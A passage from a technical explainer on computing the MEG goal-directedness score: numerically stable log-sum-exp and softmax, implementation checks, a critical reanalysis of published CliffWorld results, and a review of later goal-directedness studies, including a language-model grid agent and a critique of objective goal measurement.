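Route-choice researchers sometimes sample whole paths instead. With the right correction, this gives consistent parameter estimates, but Zimmermann and Frejinger describe the correction for prediction as an open problem. This matters for MEG because its score measures prediction, so finding the best β is not enough to compute it.

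For deterministic transitions, a fixed horizon and no discount, there is a simple way to estimate the score itself. Dividing z at the start by the number of possible runs gives the average of exp(βU) over uniformly random runs. The score at a given β, for a single start state, is therefore

$$\beta u-\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{uniform}}\big[e^{\beta U}\big],$$

where u is the observed policy's expected utility. A program can estimate the average by acting at random, without listing any states.

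The estimate fails when success is rare. Suppose an agent makes 20 two-way choices, and only one of the roughly one million possible sequences earns 1. An agent that always finds that sequence has a MEG of 20 log 2 ≈ 13.9. A thousand random runs will almost certainly miss it, so the estimated average is 1 for every β. The estimated score is then β, which the search can increase without limit. A program should therefore reject any estimate above T log |A|, but an estimate below that limit can still be badly wrong.

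## How is the log-sum-exp computed without overflow or lost precision?

The earlier listings compute each exponential directly, which is mathematically correct but can fail in floating-point arithmetic. In double precision, the usual 64-bit number format, exp(x) overflows to infinity once x is above about 710. A return of 500 at β = 2 gives x = 1,000, so the direct backup returns W = ∞. Large negative returns can cause underflow. If every action has x = −1,000, every exponential rounds to 0 and the backup returns log 0 = −∞ instead of the correct −1,000 + log |A|.

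*Accurately Computing the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2020) gives the limits for four common formats. The last column of the table applies them to a problem with four actions and no rewards, where W grows by log 4 each sweep.

| Format | Largest relative rounding error (u) | exp(x) overflows above | exp(x) becomes 0 below about | Sweeps until overflow (approx.) |
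|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double (64 bits) | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 710 | −744 | 512 |
| Single (32 bits) | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 88.7 | −103 | 64 |
| bfloat16 (16 bits) | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 88.7 | −92.2 | 64 |
| Half (16 bits) | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 11.0 | −16.6 | 8 |

A long horizon can therefore cause overflow even at β = 0. With discounting and no rewards, W levels off at log 4/(1 − γ), but exp(W) can still overflow. The limit is 139 at γ = 0.99, where exp(W) overflows single precision, and 1,386 at γ = 0.999, where it overflows double precision.

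Once a state's value becomes infinite, every earlier action that can lead to that state gets x = ∞, and its log-probability becomes ∞ − ∞, which evaluates to "not a number" (NaN). This can happen even if the best β is small, because the search for it may try much larger values.

### The shifted algorithm

The standard remedy takes the largest exponential out of the sum. For any number m,

$$\log\sum_a e^{x_a}=m+\log\sum_a e^{x_a-m}.$$

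If m is the largest x, no exponent on the right is above 0, so nothing can overflow. The largest term is exactly 1, so the sum can't be 0 either. Blanchard and colleagues recommend the following version, to which the listing adds a line for log-probabilities:

```
input: x[a] for every action a in one state
k = an action with the largest x
m = x[k]
s = sum over a ≠ k of exp(x[a] - m)
W = m + log1p(s)
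for every action a:
    π[a]    = exp(x[a] - m) / (1 + s)
    logπ[a] = (x[a] - m) - log1p(s)
```

For two actions worth 500 and 499 at β = 2, x is 1,000 and 998. Then m = 1,000, s = e⁻² = 0.135 and W = 1,000.127. The probabilities are 0.881 and 0.119, the same as for actions worth 1 and 0.

Some exponentials may still underflow to 0, but this doesn't make W less accurate. In double precision, a term that underflows is smaller than 10⁻³⁰⁰. Adding it to a sum of at least 1 wouldn't change the result, because rounding removes anything much below 10⁻¹⁶.

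The function log1p(s) computes log(1 + s) accurately when s is small. Forming 1 + s first would lose precision, as Higham explains in *What Is the Log-Sum-Exp Function?* (2021). Without log1p, a near-certain action can get a log-probability of exactly 0 instead of −s. This error is at most about 10⁻¹⁶ per decision in double precision, but it can reach 0.0005 in half precision, which adds up to 0.5 over a thousand decisions.

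Most numerical libraries include the shift. In the Python library SciPy, `logsumexp` has kept the small terms since version 1.15.0. It removes every action tied for the maximum from the sum and applies `log1p` to the rest. SciPy's `log_softmax` also shifts the values, but uses an ordinary logarithm.

### What the shift does to accuracy

The shift keeps the absolute error in W small, which is what matters for a likelihood. The relative error can be large when m is negative, because W is then the sum of a negative and a positive number that may nearly cancel. For example, two actions with x = −log 2 have W = 0, so any error is infinitely large relative to W.

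Blanchard and colleagues tested the formulas in simulated half precision on 2,500 sets of ten values from a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. The unshifted formula overflowed on 475 sets. On the other 2,025, the two formulas had identical errors 92% of the time, and the unshifted formula's error averaged 1.07 times the shifted formula's. According to their analysis, the shift is safe because rounding errors grow with the distance between x and m, but the exponential that multiplies them shrinks much faster.

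The choice of formula matters more for the probabilities. Many programs compute π as exp(x − W), which avoids a division. Blanchard and colleagues found this version mostly less accurate and recommend dividing. For n actions whose x values span a range of d, their bound on the relative error with division is

$$(n+2+2d)\,u.$$

Their bound for exp(x − W) is often not much larger, but it omits the rounding error in the final sum m + log1p(s), which they call innocuous. That error is small relative to W, but the exponential turns an absolute error in W into a relative error in π, so when W is near 1,000 it can contribute 512u. The case for division is therefore stronger than the published bounds suggest.

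In the example with x = 1,000 and 998, half precision rounds W from 1,000.127 to 1,000, so exp(x − W) gives "probabilities" of 1 and 0.135. In single precision, the probabilities add up to 0.999975. Dividing each exponential by their sum gives 0.881 and 0.119 in either format, up to rounding.

SciPy 1.4.1 computed its softmax without division, but the current version divides and cites Blanchard and colleagues. The open-source library imitation, from which MacDermott and colleagues adapted their algorithm, still avoids division by computing exp(x − W) after calling SciPy's `logsumexp`. Because imitation works in double precision, the loss of precision is negligible.

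### Log-probabilities

Computing a score requires log π, which should be calculated directly rather than by taking the logarithm of a computed probability. In the SciPy documentation's example, with inputs of 1,000 and 1, the second input's log-probability is −999, but its probability underflows to 0, so taking the logarithm of that probability returns −∞.

Suppose the observed agent takes that action once in a million decisions. The action should then contribute about −0.001 per decision to the expected log-likelihood. The computed contribution is −∞, which makes the entire expected log-likelihood −∞.

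Some programs avoid the infinity by adding a small constant, such as 10⁻¹⁰, to every probability before taking the logarithm. This replaces −999 with −23, which makes large values of β seem to fit the data far better than they do. It can also destroy the concavity that the search for β relies on. The last line of the shifted algorithm doesn't need this constant.

The likelihood of a whole run can also underflow. *Log Sum of Exponentials for Robust Sums on the Log Scale*, a blog post on statistical computing, points out that log-likelihoods of −800 are common even with modest data sets. A run of 600 uniform choices among four actions has a log-probability of −832, so multiplying its probabilities gives 0 in double precision, while adding their logarithms avoids the underflow.

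### How large is the error per decision?

The shift can't restore digits that the program lost when it stored x. Near 1,000, neighbouring double-precision numbers are 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ apart, so storing a value can change it by up to half that. As with convergence errors, an error of up to ε in each x can change a log-probability by at most 2ε. The table gives the resulting worst case.

| Format | Gap between numbers near 1,000 | Largest error per log-probability | Largest total over 1,000 decisions |
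|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Single | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.06 |
| Half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 500 |

These figures include only the error from storing x, but errors also accumulate across sweeps. With four roundings of this size per sweep, the worst-case error in each log-probability after a thousand sweeps is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ in double precision and 0.2 in single. Actual errors are usually much smaller, because rounding errors vary in sign and any error shared by all actions cancels in the softmax.

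MacDermott and colleagues report some scores as small as 0.001. Double precision is easily accurate enough for these, but single precision may not be when the horizon is long. NumPy uses double precision by default, while PyTorch and JAX use single, so PyTorch or JAX code may need to set double precision explicitly.

If single precision is unavoidable, the program can keep the stored values small by subtracting the largest W from every state's W after each sweep. This shifts all x values in the next sweep by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. To recover the unshifted W at the start, the program keeps a running offset in double precision, multiplying it by γ at each sweep and adding the amount just subtracted. If the states' values differ by about 10, single-precision numbers of that size are 64 times more closely spaced than numbers near 1,000.

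### Small, negative and very large β

Unscaled soft values lose precision near β = 0 because they grow by about (log |A|)/β for each remaining decision. With two actions, 100 decisions left and β = 10⁻¹², the unscaled soft value is about 7 × 10¹³. Double-precision numbers of that size are about 0.008 apart, so a reward of 0.001 can be lost to rounding.

This error hardly affects the probabilities, because the softmax multiplies it by β again, but it does affect anything the program computes directly from the soft values, such as the difference between two actions' values. The scaled recursion avoids the problem.

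For negative β, the shifted algorithm works unchanged if m is the largest x, not β times the largest value. For example, at β = −2, actions worth 500 and −500 have x = −1,000 and 1,000. Subtracting β times the largest value, which is −1,000, leaves exponents of 0 and 2,000, and exp(2,000) overflows.

When β is very large, rounding errors can give tied routes unequal probabilities. In double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3. Suppose one route earns 0.1 and then 0.2, while another earns 0.3 in a single step. If the program adds the rewards first and then multiplies by β = 10¹⁶, the two x values differ by 0.5, and the first route gets a probability of 0.62 instead of 0.5. In single precision, similar errors can appear at around β = 10⁷.

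A large finite β should therefore be only as large as the problem requires. If the smallest real difference in value between actions is 0.01, β = 4,000 already makes the odds against the worse action e⁴⁰ to 1. Setting β to floating-point infinity doesn't work, because ∞ × 0 is NaN. The infinite-β limit needs the exact method with one hard and one soft pass.

### Forbidden actions

Some environments don't allow every action in every state. The usual way to exclude an action is to set its x to −∞, which gives it probability 0 and leaves the other actions with the correct probabilities. This can go wrong in three ways.

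- **Multiplying by β afterwards.** If the program stores −∞ as the reward, β × (−∞) is NaN at β = 0 and +∞ for negative β. A large finite penalty such as −10⁶ is no better, because it makes the forbidden action the favourite when β is negative and gives it an equal share when β is 0. The program should set x to −∞ after the multiplication.
- **A state with no allowed actions.** Here m = −∞, and x − m is −∞ − (−∞), or NaN. SciPy's `logsumexp` handles this case and returns −∞, but its `softmax` and `log_softmax` return NaN.
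- **Multiplying by a zero probability.** A full transition table multiplies W by the transition probability for every next state, including those the action can't reach. If one of them has W = −∞, the product 0 × (−∞) is NaN, and so is the whole sum. Listing only the possible successors avoids this.

SciPy's `logsumexp` also accepts a weight for each entry. An entry with weight 0 adds nothing to the sum, even if its value is infinite or NaN, so a table of ones and zeros can mark the allowed actions.

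Forbidding actions also reduces the number of choices in a state, which changes the uniform baseline and the policy at β = 0. For MEG, it is often simpler to keep all |A| actions and let impossible moves, such as walking into a wall, leave the agent where it is.

### Checks that catch mistakes

Four checks find most errors, and each takes only a few lines of code.

1. The probabilities in every state at every time step sum to one. The imitation library tests this, and also that no probability is negative.
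2. At β = 0, every action has probability 1/|A| and the score is 0.
3. With a fixed horizon, adding a constant c to every reward leaves the probabilities and the score unchanged, while W at the start rises by βcT without discounting. A constant of 1,000 also tests the protection against overflow.
4. For an observed policy with known probabilities, the direct sum of log-probabilities equals βu − E[W₀], where u is the policy's expected utility.

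The next table shows which checks reveal some common mistakes, on a problem with several decisions and random transitions.

| Mistake | Rows sum to one | Uniform at β = 0 | Constant reward | Two formulas agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unshifted exponentials, large values | Reveals it | Only on a long horizon | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| Hard backups, then a softmax | – | – | – | Reveals it |
| Chance outcomes averaged inside the exponential | – | – | – | Reveals it |
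| One time step's policy used at every step | – | – | – | Reveals it |
| Runs that end early get W = 0 | – | Reveals it | Reveals it | – |

If the program computes the softmax by division, the rows sum to one whatever W is, so the first check is weaker, though it still detects NaN. The last row of the table shows why the second and third checks are worth running even when the two formulas agree, since the telescoping identity also holds for runs of unequal length.

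The comparisons need a tolerance. In double precision, a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ on the total score is loose enough to allow for rounding error over a thousand decisions with values near 1,000, and the mistakes in the table usually cause much larger differences. The imitation library checks its row sums with NumPy's default tolerance for comparing arrays, about 10⁻⁵, so the single-precision row that summed to 0.999975 would fail that test.

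The earlier test on the two-step example with the random transition can also check the arithmetic. With 1,000 added to every reward and β = 1, the probability of "go" should still be 0.577.

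## What has the computation shown when it was run?

MacDermott and colleagues tested both of their algorithms on one small problem, CliffWorld, and published scores for thirteen policies. Most of the results are in the expected direction, but several scores are hard to reconcile with the definition of the score, probably because some of the fits hadn't converged.

### The set-up

CliffWorld is a grid four squares high and ten wide. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. The squares between the two corners are a cliff, so a good route goes down, across and back up. With probability 0.3, wind carries the agent one square above where it was heading. A step in the goal square earns +10, a step on the cliff −10 and a step anywhere else −1.

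For the known-utility score, the program uses these rewards. For the unknown-utility score, a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units assigns a utility to each square, and the program fits the network and β together. All of the computations ran on an ordinary laptop with 24 GB of memory.

MacDermott and colleagues don't state the horizon, discount, learning rate or stopping rule. They refer readers to their released code, which comes with a notebook for other small MDPs. The code adapts an algorithm from the imitation library. The library's tutorial, *Learn a Reward Function using Maximum Conditional Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, uses a smaller CliffWorld. The table lists the settings of the library and the tutorial, which may differ from those used for the published scores.

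| Setting | Library default | Tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | – | 4 by 7 |
| Horizon | Set by the environment, must be finite | 40 |
| Discount | None (γ = 1) | None |
| Optimiser and learning rate | Adam, 0.01 | Adam, 0.01 |
| Maximum iterations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stops earlier if | No state's visit frequency is off by more than 0.001, or the gradient's norm is at most 0.0001 | Same |
| Reward network | Supplied by the user | One hidden layer of 256 units |

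The library has no separate β, so the search for β must have had settings of its own.

The published scores imply a horizon of at least 29 steps. The highest score is 37.8, and a decision among four actions can add at most log 4 ≈ 1.39, so reaching that score takes at least 28 decisions. The final action adds nothing because the rewards depend only on the current square, which brings the minimum to 29. The horizon is probably 40 or more, because if walls block movement, two of the four actions (up and right) keep the agent in the goal corner, and no model in the family can then score more than log 2 ≈ 0.69 per decision after arrival.

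The imitation code's visit frequencies include the state reached after the last action, but its backup gives no reward for that state, so an expected utility computed from those frequencies includes one reward too many. The training loop also computes the model policy without a discount, whatever discount the user sets.

### Larger goals

In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues extended the goal along the top row and the right-hand column and scored an optimal policy for each version. The unknown-utility figures are averages over several random initialisations of the network.

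| Length of goal region | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

They attribute the fall in the known-utility score to more policies doing well when the goal is easier, which makes doing well weaker evidence of pursuing the goal. The unknown-utility score stays high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy better than the true reward does.

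The explanation is correct but incomplete, because much of the fall seems to come from what happens after the agent reaches the goal. With one goal square, an optimal agent scores 0.69 per decision once it is there. If the next square in the row and the next in the column also become goals, all four actions from the corner are safe, and the earlier recursion for N gives a score of only about 0.25 per decision. Over thirty decisions, that difference accounts for 13 of the 16 points lost between lengths 1 and 2. The score therefore depends heavily on how many actions are safe at the goal, and it would be quite different if the task ended on arrival.

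The rise from 16.8 to 18.9 can't be random variation, because the known-utility calculation is deterministic. The rise could be real. If a new goal square can be reached sooner, but only by one route, that route replaces several tied ones and the score goes up. Or the fit at length 3 may have stopped too soon, which would make 16.8 too low because Algorithm 1 approaches an optimal policy's score from below.

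At length 1, the unknown-utility score is lower than the known-utility score. This can't be true of the exact values if the network can represent the true reward, because the maximum over a class is at least as high as the score of any member. A network with 256 hidden units should be able to assign any set of values to 40 squares, provided each square has a different input. The optimisation was probably unfinished and fell short of the maximum by at least 3.5 on average. Using the best run instead of the average would make the shortfall smaller, because the best run gives the tightest lower bound.

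The tutorial shows how slowly such a fit can converge. After 750 iterations, even with exact visit frequencies, the largest gap between the model's frequencies and the expert's was still 0.047, far above the stopping threshold of 0.001. The final model's behaviour was already almost right, with an average return of 324.8 against the expert's 325.1. But the fitted reward was wrongly almost as high on squares just below the goal as on the goal itself, because the wind eventually lifts the agent the rest of the way.

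When ten recorded runs replaced the exact frequencies, the gap stayed at about 0.51 from iteration 250 to 750, while the size of the network's weights more than doubled. Probably no reward function could close that gap, because the ten runs contain chance gusts of wind that no policy would reproduce on average.

The unknown-utility scores also depend on how the planner breaks ties. When two routes are equally good, an optimal policy that always takes the same one appears to have a narrower goal than one that picks between them at random, although both get the same known-utility score.

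### Adding random actions

The other experiment used ε-greedy policies, which take a random action with probability ε and the optimal action otherwise.

| ε | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 ± 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 ± 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 ± 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 ± 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 ± 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.003 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 ± 0.002 |
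| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 ± 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 ± 0.007 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the policy becomes more random, which is what MacDermott and colleagues set out to show. The first row stands out. An optimal policy scores 37.8 on the original reward, and making one action in ten random cuts that to 2.4. The score should drop somewhat, because it follows the return and the curve is steepest near the best return, but 94% looks far too large.

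A rough calculation shows why. If walls block movement, as assumed earlier, an agent that has reached the goal leaves that square on about 4% of steps at ε = 0.1 and nearly always returns at once. With β = 0.2, the soft-optimal model gives each of the two staying actions a probability of 0.466, stepping down 0.065 and stepping onto the cliff 0.004. Those predictions score an average of about 0.48 per decision, compared with 0.69 for the optimal policy, so the random actions should reduce the score earned at the goal by roughly a third. Thirty such decisions alone would give about 14, six times the published total.

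The unknown-utility scores support the same conclusion, falling by only a quarter, from 34.3 to 26.1. They also make the known-utility figure harder to explain. No utility function over squares could score more than about 0.52 per decision at the goal, so the true reward already describes the agent's behaviour there almost as well as any such function could.

One possible explanation is a poorly fitted β. In the same calculation, β = 1 gives a score of about zero, because the model then assigns almost no probability to a step off the goal, and each such step lowers the score sharply. With rewards of this size over dozens of steps, the gradient at β = 0 can be in the hundreds, so gradient ascent with a fixed learning rate can easily overshoot. The two experiments may also have used different settings. Rerunning the first row with bisection instead of gradient ascent would show in seconds whether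 a poor fit is the cause.

The bottom of the table also has problems. Between ε = 0.7 and ε = 0.9, the maximum possible gain over uniform guessing falls by 88%, from 0.118 to 0.014 per decision. The unknown-utility score falls by only 9%, after dropping tenfold in the previous row. The optimiser appears to have stalled. The known-utility score rises from 0.001 to 0.008. An imprecise β could explain this rise, as could a policy at 0.9 that did worse than uniform choice, since the score ignores the direction of the difference.

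None of this affects the theory, and the known-utility scores for goals of length 1 and 2 are about what a horizon in the forties would give. But the ε-greedy scores shouldn't serve as reference values for testing a new implementation.

### A language-model agent in a grid

Later studies of goal-directedness have mostly used other measures. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, which shares an author with the MEG paper, tested models on tasks such as building towers from blocks. It first estimates relevant capabilities, such as how accurately the model can measure a block, and then works out the performance those capabilities would allow. A score of 1 means the model used its capabilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than random. An agent can therefore score 1 on a task it often fails. MEG doesn't adjust for capabilities, so an agent that pursues a goal with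 little skill can get the same score as one that is indifferent to it.

The later experiment closest to CliffWorld is by Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. They ran the model ten times on each of 300 grids, which ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and in layout from no obstacles to a full maze.

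They cite MEG but compare the agent with an optimal policy, which they find with A*, a standard shortest-path search. Because the reference policy is optimal, they can't use a log-likelihood score. They instead report the share of moves that are optimal and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and is always finite. In the evaluation that broke results down by grid, accuracy fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% with no obstacles to 66.6% in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

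Soft backups would have taken little computation here, with at most 225 squares, four actions and no randomness in the moves. They would also have distinguished small mistakes from large ones, whereas accuracy counts a one-step detour and a walk into a dead end equally. Arghal and colleagues found by other means that when two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The MEG score for reaching the goal would have missed this preference because both routes have the same utility. Detecting it would require scoring a second utility function that rewards collecting the key.

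Arghal and colleagues also trained a small classifier to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activations. On average, 57.9% of the agent's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Such moves would count against the goal in a MEG score computed on the real grid, even if the agent was pursuing that goal with a mistaken picture of where things were.

I would be careful with that percentage because the agent's moves matched the real grid better than the reconstructed one overall. On the smallest grids, the match rates were 97.3% and 90.1%, respectively. Also, in an open grid, two of the four possible first moves often begin a shortest path, so some mistakes would match even an unrelated map by chance.

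### The August 2025 critique

Arghal and colleagues turned to internal activations partly in response to Rajcic and Søgaard, who argued in August 2025 that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from behaviour or from a system's internals. Their examples described earlier, of a mouse with no cheese and a mouse facing a black hole, both depend on a utility function that the agent can't affect.

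*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) addresses the same difficulty. It notes that anything can be described as optimising a constant utility function, and that this description makes no false predictions, but its predictions are all vacuous. It therefore defines a "non-trivial" agent as one whose behaviour changes when its circumstances do. A score of 0 for the cheeseless mouse fits that approach.

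Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about granularity is more serious. They ask how a measure could separate a goal from the same goal with an added condition, such as eating cheese and eating this particular cheese. In CliffWorld at length 4, for example, the same optimal policy scores 18.9 for the full goal region and 35.4 for whatever narrower utility the network found. The higher score doesn't show that the agent was pursuing the narrower goal, since the planner was given the wider one. Fitting a richer class of utility functions can only raise the exact score, so the comparison is biased towards specific goals. MacDermott and colleagues mention a penalty on complex utility functions as a possible correction, but their algorithms don't include it.

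Other agents present a further problem. In the critique's example, two mice smell the same cheese, watch each other and move at the same time. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that this mutual influence creates cycles in the causal model, and that solving for an equilibrium takes time exponential in the number of decisions.

This objection seems too pessimistic for scoring one mouse's past behaviour. If the other mouse's policy is known and fixed, it is part of the environment. On a 40-square grid, the state would be the pair of positions, which gives 1,600 states, and soft value iteration would handle that easily. A fixed policy can't capture a rival that changes its strategy in response, so the objection holds for predicting how the pair would behave if one of them changed. It also holds for the example as stated, because those mice don't know where they are, and a backup over positions only applies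 if they do.

Jørgensen and colleagues study the strategic case, asking when a group is predictable as if it were a single agent, an idea of Dennett's that also motivates MEG. Their model agents always choose a best response to the others, however, so the model has no β and does not allow for mistakes. In a simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries voted on pollution levels, and a simpler model treated each country as one agent. Compared with always predicting the original outcome, the simpler model cut the error by 95.0% when votes were settled by the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges voters for the costs they impose on others, and by 88.6% when the median vote won. When a random citizen decided, it did 9.3% worse. These results show that the predictive approach can work when agents interact strategically, at least in a problem with convenient formulas for the equilibrium,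 but the simulation did not test whether soft backups can.

An experiment by Rajcic and Søgaard is evidence against methods that look for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small classifiers, each on one of two tasks, then trained another classifier to tell from the raw weights which task each had learned. It did no better than chance. Arghal and colleagues got more encouraging results, recovering the rough position of the goal from activations. But the goal was marked on the map in the prompt, and a model can represent a location without having it as a goal. When they altered the activations at a single layer to move the goal, the agent's choices didn't change.

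Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to study how agents behave in realistic simulations, without assigning them goals. They acknowledge that a simulation may not match how people later use the agents. They are open to using measures like MEG as practical tools, provided that users state the modelling assumptions and keep to suitable settings. This is close to the position of MacDermott and colleagues, who treat the score as a measure of evidence.
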